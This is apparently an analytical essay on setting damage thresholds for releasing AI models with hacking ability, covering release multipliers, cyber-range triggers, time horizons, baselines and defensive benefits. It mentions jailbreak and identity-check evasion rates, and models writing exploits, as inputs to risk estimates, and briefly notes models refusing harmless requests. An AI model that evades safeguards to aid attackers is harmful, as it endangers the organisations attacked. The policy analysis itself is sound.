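Anterola and colleagues calculate the release multiplier by multiplying together the share of attackers who can get the model, the share of its ability that remains after safety filters, the speed at which attackers can use it, and how often misuse goes undetected. They then add an allowance for leaks, such as theft of the model. They assign a separate multiplier to each level of attacker, because a state can set up a front company to pass an identity check more easily than a hobbyist can.

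| Release condition | Multiplier | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the company's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted customers | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

These multipliers are also guesses, and whether vetted access is acceptable depends on them. Its expected damage of $0.32 billion is below the $1 billion reference, but would exceed it if vetting were a little over three times as leaky as assumed. Anterola and colleagues treat the multipliers as targets for an auditor to check. An auditor would need to know how often criminals pass identity checks, how often jailbreaks work and how easily attackers take over customers' accounts. Most of this information is not public.

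A company's own multiplier also matters less once someone else publishes an equally capable model. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was well behind the latest leading models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3's successor performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's files in November. By that measure, restricting a model like Mythos 5 keeps its hacking ability from the public for about five months. Those months are valuable if defenders use them to fix flaws, but a yearly estimate that applies the vetted-access multiplier to all 12 months would overstate the benefit.

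### A trigger that one success can set off

Anterola and colleagues propose that every company strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete The Last Ones at a rate "distinguishable from zero". The tester would fix the number of runs and the computing budget in advance. The rule would apply if the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for the true success rate given the number of successes observed, is above zero. Using the lower end is meant to prevent a single lucky run from triggering the rule.

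The rule does not provide the protection they want. With no successes, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is exactly zero. With one or more, it is always above zero, because a model that could never succeed would not have succeeded once. For one success in n runs, the 95% interval starts at:

lower bound = 1 − 0.975^(1/n)

That is about 0.25% for ten runs and 0.0025% for 1,000. Both are above zero, so even with the interval, the rule requires only one success.

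The outcome then depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that completes the attack 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of setting off the trigger in ten runs and a 63% chance in 100. Ten runs can also miss a model with a 20% success rate, which would fail all of them about 11% of the time.

A tester could fix this by requiring the lower bound to exceed some positive rate, such as 5%, which would take three successes in ten runs. GPT-5.5 would miss this threshold with the two successes that Anterola and colleagues use, but meet it with the three that AISI reports. Mythos Preview would meet it easily, since six successes give a lower bound of about 26%. Anterola and colleagues avoided a specific rate because they would have had to defend it, and because the first complete attack seemed a natural turning point.

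Acting after one success can also be justified, because attackers can try again. A model that works 1% of the time may be good enough for a criminal who can make 100 attempts. But in that case, the rule should explicitly require only one success.

Whichever version a company used, the trigger would not come from the damage calculation. Anterola and colleagues say the trigger would stand even if their dollar estimates changed. Those estimates imply an earlier trigger, because they put the added damage from a model with no successes at $49.9 billion under public access. Their paper makes a reasonable case for paying attention to complete attacks, but it doesn't derive a capability threshold from a damage limit.

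### The Bayesian-network proposal

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a more flexible method in January 2026. Their paper, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain quantities joined by arrows. Each arrow means that the quantity it starts from affects the probability of the quantity it points to. An analyst who gets new evidence about one quantity can update the probabilities of the others.

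Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model makes phishing much more effective. A test then finds that people fall for its messages unusually often. The analyst would expect this result 80% of the time if the model does make phishing much more effective and 20% of the time if it doesn't, so the probability rises from 20% to 50%. A later rise in reported fraud could change the probability again, and the estimate of damage would change with it.

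SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network, but a simplified one that runs only from a benchmark score to a year's damage. It can't be used, for example, to calculate how success at one stage changes the chance of success at another. The Berkeley researchers want to combine benchmarks with other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse a model and data on real attacks, and to keep updating the result.

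Their case study is phishing, which they break down into parts such as how realistic the messages are, how well attackers can tailor them to each victim, how much of the work AI can automate, and how defenders respond. This is a useful choice because phishing is the largest item in Anterola's calculation and the one that hacking benchmarks measure least.

The drawback of this flexibility is that an analyst has to supply a probability for every combination of causes. A quantity with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. SaferAI simplified its network partly to avoid asking experts for so many numbers. The Berkeley researchers demonstrate the approach without proposing a single threshold, so they have not yet had to choose a final number.

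### What hacking tests leave out

The main objection to all these methods is that tests leave out much of what determines real damage. In July 2026, AISI noted that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real company might notice an intruder at the fifth step and disconnect the network. Zero Energy's stronger security partly addresses this objection, and AISI has said it is adding active defences to its tests.

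SaferAI leaves new defences out of its scenarios, arguing that attackers usually adopt AI faster than defenders do. That is plausible for the first few months after a release, but less so for a whole year. Anterola and colleagues instead tried several values for the share of added damage that defenders' use of AI would prevent. If it prevented 75% of the added damage from phishing, email fraud, common malware and ransomware at smaller firms, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. If it prevented all of that damage, the total would still be about $18 billion.

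Tests also leave out attackers' choices. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding tool to extort 17 organisations in a month in early 2025. At that pace, the total would be about 200 organisations a year, as many as SaferAI expects a ten-person gang to target without AI. SaferAI's simulated experts never found the number of attempts per attacker to be the main way that AI increases damage, partly because they expected more attempts to attract the police. This is a single, unusually striking case, but if it proved typical, they would have been wrong about one of the four factors in every scenario.

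Real targets also change, so an estimate of loss per success can go out of date within a year even if AI does not improve. SaferAI uses the ransomware group LockBit as a historical model for its small-business scenario. LockBit's affiliates received an average ransom of about $30,000 in 2024 and only about $5,000 in 2025, after police disrupted the group. Both are far below the $100,000 in the scenario, although other gangs may have collected more.

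Some errors run in the other direction. AISI uses simple supporting software and limits how much text a model can process, so its scores understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve. Nobody knows how large the opposing errors are, so they may not cancel out.

SaferAI's researchers agree that controlled experiments would be better evidence than benchmark scores. An experimenter could give some attackers AI, withhold it from others and compare how often each group succeeds. But such studies are expensive, nobody can run one on a leading state's hackers, and they can measure only models that already exist. A method based on benchmarks can at least produce a forecast for models more capable than today's.

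The researchers also argue that specific numbers let critics identify exactly where they disagree, which is the strongest reason to publish the calculations despite their flaws. Someone who doubts Anterola's $67.9 billion, for example, can start by questioning the 16 million extra phishing attempts, which account for more of the total than everything the cyber range measures.

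## Choosing the amount, the period and the baseline

To decide from a damage forecast whether an AI model should be released, its developer or a regulator must first choose how much added damage is too much, over what period, and compared with what. Each choice can change whether the model crosses the threshold, and people would still have to make all three even with better data on losses or a perfect forecast.

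### How large the limit should be

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators in other industries have chosen acceptable levels of risk in three ways. Some based them on risks that people already accept, such as driving. A few weighed costs against benefits. Most copied limits from another industry or country, much as New York copied California's $1 billion figure.

The usual dollar amounts have little justification. California's law sets $1 billion without deriving it. A limit of $10 billion at least matches a past event, since NotPetya cost about that much, and Van der Merwe prefers it to $100 billion for attacks on the power grid. OpenAI chose hundreds of billions to reserve its closest attention for the most severe risks. That explains why the amount is large, but not why it isn't $50 billion or $1 trillion.

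Shipping regulators tried a more systematic method. They estimated how much revenue aviation earns for each death it causes, treating revenue as a measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. An AI regulator could similarly set a ratio of expected damage to revenue. If it accepted $1 of expected damage for every $20 of revenue, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could add $1 billion in expected damage a year. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue misses many benefits of AI, such as scientific advances. The method would also let a company cause more damage just because its sales had grown.

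A tenfold increase in the limit doesn't always change the decision. In the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion in damage a year. Under a limit of either $1 billion or $10 billion, the developer would have to restrict the model to vetted customers, because safety filters alone would leave $39.3 billion of that damage. Under a limit of $100 billion, it could offer the model to everyone without filters.

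None of these three limits would produce a capability threshold on the cyber range that Anterola's group used. Under public access, their estimate of total damage ranges from $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack to $79.9 billion for one that always does, so every model falls between $10 billion and $100 billion. A limit of $60 billion would put the threshold at a success rate of about one in three. Most of the inputs are guesses, but the problem would remain with better ones, because a damage limit can define a capability threshold only if the tested ability determines whether damage exceeds the limit.

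The effect of a limit also depends on how many kinds of attack share it. American regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the total about the same. If an AI developer applied a $1 billion limit separately to worms, blackouts and fraud, its model could add almost $3 billion in damage without exceeding any of the limits.

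### Deaths and dollars on one scale

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. Economists compare deaths with money using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. American transport officials use a slightly higher value.

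If each death is valued at $13 million, 50 deaths are equivalent to $650 million, and $1 billion is equivalent to about 77 deaths. The limits of 50 deaths and $1 billion in California's definition are therefore fairly consistent. The bill's earlier limit of 100 deaths was equivalent to $1.3 billion. Fifty serious injuries would be valued at much less than 50 deaths, so the law is stricter about injuries than about monetary damage.

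OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is less consistent. At $13 million per death, 2,000 deaths are equivalent to $26 billion, but its financial limit starts at about $200 billion, which is equivalent to more than 15,000 deaths.

With a common scale, an analyst can also add deaths to financial losses. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million in property would fall below both of California's limits, although the combined harm would be $1.42 billion.

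Converting deaths into dollars based on willingness to pay values lives more highly in richer countries, because people there can pay more to reduce risks. Halstead and Righetti note that early reports by the UN's climate panel made the value of a life proportional to national income, so a death in a poor country counted for much less. A developer whose models are available worldwide could avoid this by using one value everywhere. It could also avoid the disputed conversion by keeping deaths and dollars separate, as Anterola and colleagues do for biological weapons.

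### Expected damage and the chance of a large loss

Suppose one AI model helps criminals steal an extra $1 billion a year through thousands of small frauds. Another model adds no fraud but creates a 1% chance each year of a worm that does $100 billion in damage. Both add $1 billion a year in expected damage, so a limit on expected damage treats them the same. A developer could distinguish them by limiting the chance of a large loss instead, but which model exceeds that limit depends on how the developer words it.

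| Rule | Fraud model | Worm model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage of no more than $2 billion a year | Passes | Passes |
| No more than a 0.1% yearly chance of a single attack costing over $10 billion | Passes | Fails |
| No more than a 5% yearly chance of total added damage over $500 million | Fails | Passes |

The same conflict appears in Anterola and colleagues' calculation. Only two of their ten attack types cost more than $1 billion per attack: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and a national-scale compromise, at $10 billion. Multiplying the extra attempts by the chance of success gives about 0.0026 extra successes of these two types per year, or one every 380 years. The AI model adds $67.9 billion a year in expected damage, but only about a 0.3% yearly chance of a single attack costing over $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues therefore warn against treating their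 yearly total as a breach of California's limit, which applies to single incidents.

The 0.3% is probably too low because the calculation assumes that all attacks of the same type cost the same amount. It includes about 0.35 extra successful attacks a year through software suppliers, at $500 million each. If one in ten of those cost more than $1 billion, the yearly chance of an attack that costly would rise to nearly 4%.

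When losses have a heavy tail, a limit on the chance of losing more than $10 billion also has the advantage of not depending on the largest loss an analyst assumes. However, it treats a 1% chance of losing $11 billion the same as a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion.

### Frequency-severity curves

Industrial regulators often solve this by setting a limit for each size of accident. They draw a line on a graph with the number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people on the vertical axis. A facility passes if its curve stays below the line everywhere. Some regulators draw two lines. Risks above the upper line are unacceptable, and risks below the lower one need no further action. Between the lines, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

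The slope of the line reflects how much worse the regulator considers one large accident than several small ones. If the permitted frequency falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in deaths, the regulator treats an accident that kills 100 people as ten times as bad as one that kills ten. The Dutch limit for nuclear power falls a hundredfold instead. Koessler and colleagues give a formula that works out to 1 in 100,000 per year for ten deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths.

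An AI developer could replace deaths with dollars. The limits below are invented, but the last column uses the Dutch slope.

| Cost of a single attack | Permitted yearly chance, tenfold slope | Permitted yearly chance, hundredfold slope |
|---|---|---|
| At least $1 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| At least $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| At least $100 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |

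The worm model's 1 in 100 chance of causing $100 billion in damage is 100 times the limit with the tenfold slope and 10,000 times the limit with the hundredfold slope. The fraud model passes because no single theft is large, so a developer that used such a curve would also need a limit on total damage per year.

Nobody could check a 1-in-a-million yearly chance against experience, and other industries don't agree on how low such probabilities should be. Koessler and colleagues report that, for accidents that kill 1,000 people, British authorities accept a yearly probability of 1 in a million in the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss authorities accept only 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels. An AI developer copying an industrial limit could therefore choose between numbers that differ by a factor of 100,000.

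### How long to count the damage

A model that adds $1 billion in damage a month stays under a $10 billion limit over six months but exceeds it over a year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months may suit AI because it matches the business year. They add that a shorter period calls for a lower limit. A limit of $5 billion over six months is equivalent to $10 billion over 12.

This adjustment fails if the damage changes over time. Halstead and Righetti expect a new model to help attackers first, but think defenders could start to benefit about 6 to 12 months after its release, as software that developers have checked with AI replaces older versions. Suppose a model adds $1 billion in damage a month for three months, has no net effect for the next three, and then prevents $500 million a month for six months. The total is $3 billion after six months and zero after a year. A developer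 that looked only at the yearly total would miss the $3 billion in damage from the first three months.

Halstead and Righetti recommend that developers setting capability thresholds count expected costs over about 6 to 12 months. Their main reason is that a company's safeguards stop helping once attackers can download an equally capable model from someone else and remove its safeguards, which they estimate takes about six months.

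Their other reason concerns laws that apply only to models trained with a lot of computing power. Better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. Some models below a law's cutoff can therefore match the leading models in less than a year, and attackers can switch to them.

Newer measurements are broadly consistent with a delay of about six months, but they vary with the test. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in hacking ability as of October 2026. Epoch AI also found that the gap in general ability has averaged four months since January. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for public tests.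 AISI's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 implies a gap of about five months.

Epoch's data also support the argument about computing power. Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from January 2026, got about the same general score as xAI's Grok 4, which came out less than seven months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 86 times as much computation to train, though it labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative. Its estimate for K2.5 is below the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk.

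The case for a short period is weaker for a company that publishes a downloadable model, because it can't recall the model and may itself be the one that ends its competitors' lead. It would be safer for the company to assume that no equivalent model will follow, and to count the damage until better defences make the model's attacks ineffective. If it assumed instead that someone else would have published a similar model a few months later, it would count only those months of damage. But if every such company respected a threshold, nobody would publish the later model, and the first one could keep causing damage for years.

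Some attacks also continue past the end of the period. Hackers studied the Ukrainian electricity networks for about six months before the 2015 blackout. If a group began similar work with a model's help ten months after the model's release, the damage would occur at about 16 months and fall outside a one-year total. A developer could include this damage by counting all losses from attacks that start within the period, even if the losses occur later.

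### Comparing a model with its rivals

Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the increase in harm in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase means far more deaths when the danger is common, like heart attacks, than when it is rare, like shark attacks. They leave open whether the baseline should include AI models that are already available and, if so, whether to count the company's own models or only its competitors'.

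Suppose five companies have equally capable models. Releasing any one of them alone would add $8 billion in damage a year. A second release would add only $1 billion because attackers would already have most of what they need, and the next three would add $500 million, $300 million and $200 million. Together, the five releases would add $10 billion a year.

| What each company compares its model with | Damage attributed to each company | Sum for all five |
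|---|---|---|
| A world with the other four models | $200 million | $1 billion |
| A world with none of the five models | $8 billion | $40 billion |
| An average over every possible order of release | $2 billion | $10 billion |

If each company counts only the damage its model adds to that of the other four, all five stay below a $1 billion limit, and $9 billion of the damage isn't attributed to any of them. If they all use a world without any of these models as the baseline, they count much of the same damage several times. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the actual total among the companies by averaging the damage each model adds over every possible order of release. It would be hard to use because somebody would have to estimate the damage from every combination of models.

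The problem is worse if companies also include models they expect their competitors to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then act recklessly partly because it expected the others to do so. The argument for counting damage for only 6 to 12 months has a similar weakness, because it assumes that future downloadable models will be released.

Comparing a company with its rivals does correctly estimate what it could achieve by holding back alone. In the example, one company would prevent only $200 million in damage and might lose its customers, while all five companies acting together would prevent $10 billion. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic calling safety "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind writing that its framework reduces risk effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". A baseline without any of the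 companies' models therefore seems better for an industry-wide threshold, even though it overstates each company's contribution.

### Subtracting defensive benefits

Added expected damage is a net amount, so losses the model prevents should reduce it. AI has helped defenders find flaws. Halstead and Righetti report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in Firefox in two weeks. Fourteen were serious, about a fifth of the number of serious flaws Firefox's developers had fixed in the previous year. Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including one that was 27 years old.

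A published fix can also help attackers until users install it, because it shows where the flaw was. In one test, Mythos Preview produced demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the fix becoming available. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

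People who update quickly benefit more from AI-assisted defence. When attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software in 2021, owners updated 80% of servers within ten days of the fix and more than 92% within 23 days. Attackers could still target the rest. Small firms with no security staff are probably more likely to update late, so a net total could hide the harm to them.

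The balance also differs between crimes. Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature against phishing, email fraud and common malware, because large providers can see patterns across many attacks. These crimes, together with ransomware at smaller firms, make up 73% of their estimate, so better defence could greatly reduce that total. But they describe this view of defensive AI as their own judgement, not a measurement.

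AI could reduce damage even if it helps attackers more than defenders. Halstead and Righetti give the example of AI that makes it cheaper for leading states to build a worm. If those states almost never want to release one, and defenders use the same AI to fix flaws, overall risk can fall.

Large defensive benefits may not justify a public release, because a release restricted to vetted defenders can provide many of the same benefits. Suppose a public release would add $10 billion in losses from attacks and prevent $6 billion in other losses, while a restricted release would add $1 billion and prevent $5 billion. Moving from restricted to public release would prevent another $1 billion in losses but add $9 billion. A developer that subtracted the full $6 billion when judging the public release would be counting $5 billion in benefits that the restricted release would also provide.

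### The cost of restricting a model

Restrictions also prevent useful work when a model refuses ordinary customers' harmless requests. Koessler and colleagues say that whoever sets a risk threshold should consider the technology's benefits, for instance by allowing more risk when the benefits are greater. A company shouldn't subtract those benefits again each time it tests a model, because they would then count twice and almost any profitable model could pass.

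The system with two lines limits the role of costs. Above the upper line, a developer must reduce the risk whatever the cost. Between the lines, it can stop adding safeguards when their cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to their benefits. Suppose a safeguard costs $300 million a year and prevents $200 million in expected damage. It would fail a simple cost-benefit test. But if "grossly disproportionate" meant ten times the benefit, the developer would still have to adopt it.

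### How well newer estimates answer the objections to risk thresholds

Companies already make these choices whenever they release a model, usually without stating them. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Measuring different dangers in the same units also lets the company spend its safety budget more consistently. A limit on harm leaves companies free to find better safeguards, whereas a rule requiring particular safeguards may soon be out of date.

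Their main objection to risk thresholds was that nobody could estimate AI risks reliably. In 2024, analysts had little data on past incidents and few well-developed risk models. GovAI, SaferAI and Anterola's group have since published detailed models, but the results are still rough. Halstead and Righetti's worm model uses estimates from the authors, experts and superforecasters. For each set of estimates, the upper end of the 90% interval is 10 to 100 times the lower end, and the medians from the three sets usually fall within a factor of ten of one another. Anterola and colleagues' total does not yet reflect the uncertainty in all their inputs.

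Koessler's group also worried that risk thresholds would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. If a company publishes its calculations, outsiders can challenge each assumption, but the company could still choose convenient ones. Using the model by Anterola's group, a company with a $50 billion limit could bring its damage estimate for public release below the limit by lowering every assumed increase in attempted attacks by 30%. For phishing, the increase would fall from 20% to 14%, and nobody has data that could prove 14% wrong. With a $1 billion limit, the company would have to claim that AI increases phishing attempts by less than 0.3%, which would be much harder to defend.

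Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate different steps of an attack, so that nobody controls the total. SaferAI instead had each of its human experts estimate all ten factors in the ransomware scenario. Regulators could also check companies' estimates or make their own, using intelligence about attackers that companies lack. Righetti now leads threat modelling at OpenAI, so at least one company has someone who can make these estimates.

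Another objection, which the newer models don't resolve, is that developers can't foresee or be responsible for everything people do with a general-purpose technology. Koessler and colleagues respond that regulators can specify which harms count. They think the case for risk thresholds is especially strong when a single event causes large-scale harm and no other company that built on the model could be held accountable. Regulators who counted only those cases would leave out cumulative harm, including the $1 billion a year from the fraud model.

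The newer estimates are also most conclusive when the limit is too low to be useful. The calculation by Anterola and colleagues shows fairly convincingly that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion in damage a year, but it doesn't show whether the added damage would exceed $100 billion.

Koessler and colleagues advise letting risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, which seems right for now. For example, they suggest that a company whose estimate exceeds its limit could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests, before releasing the model.
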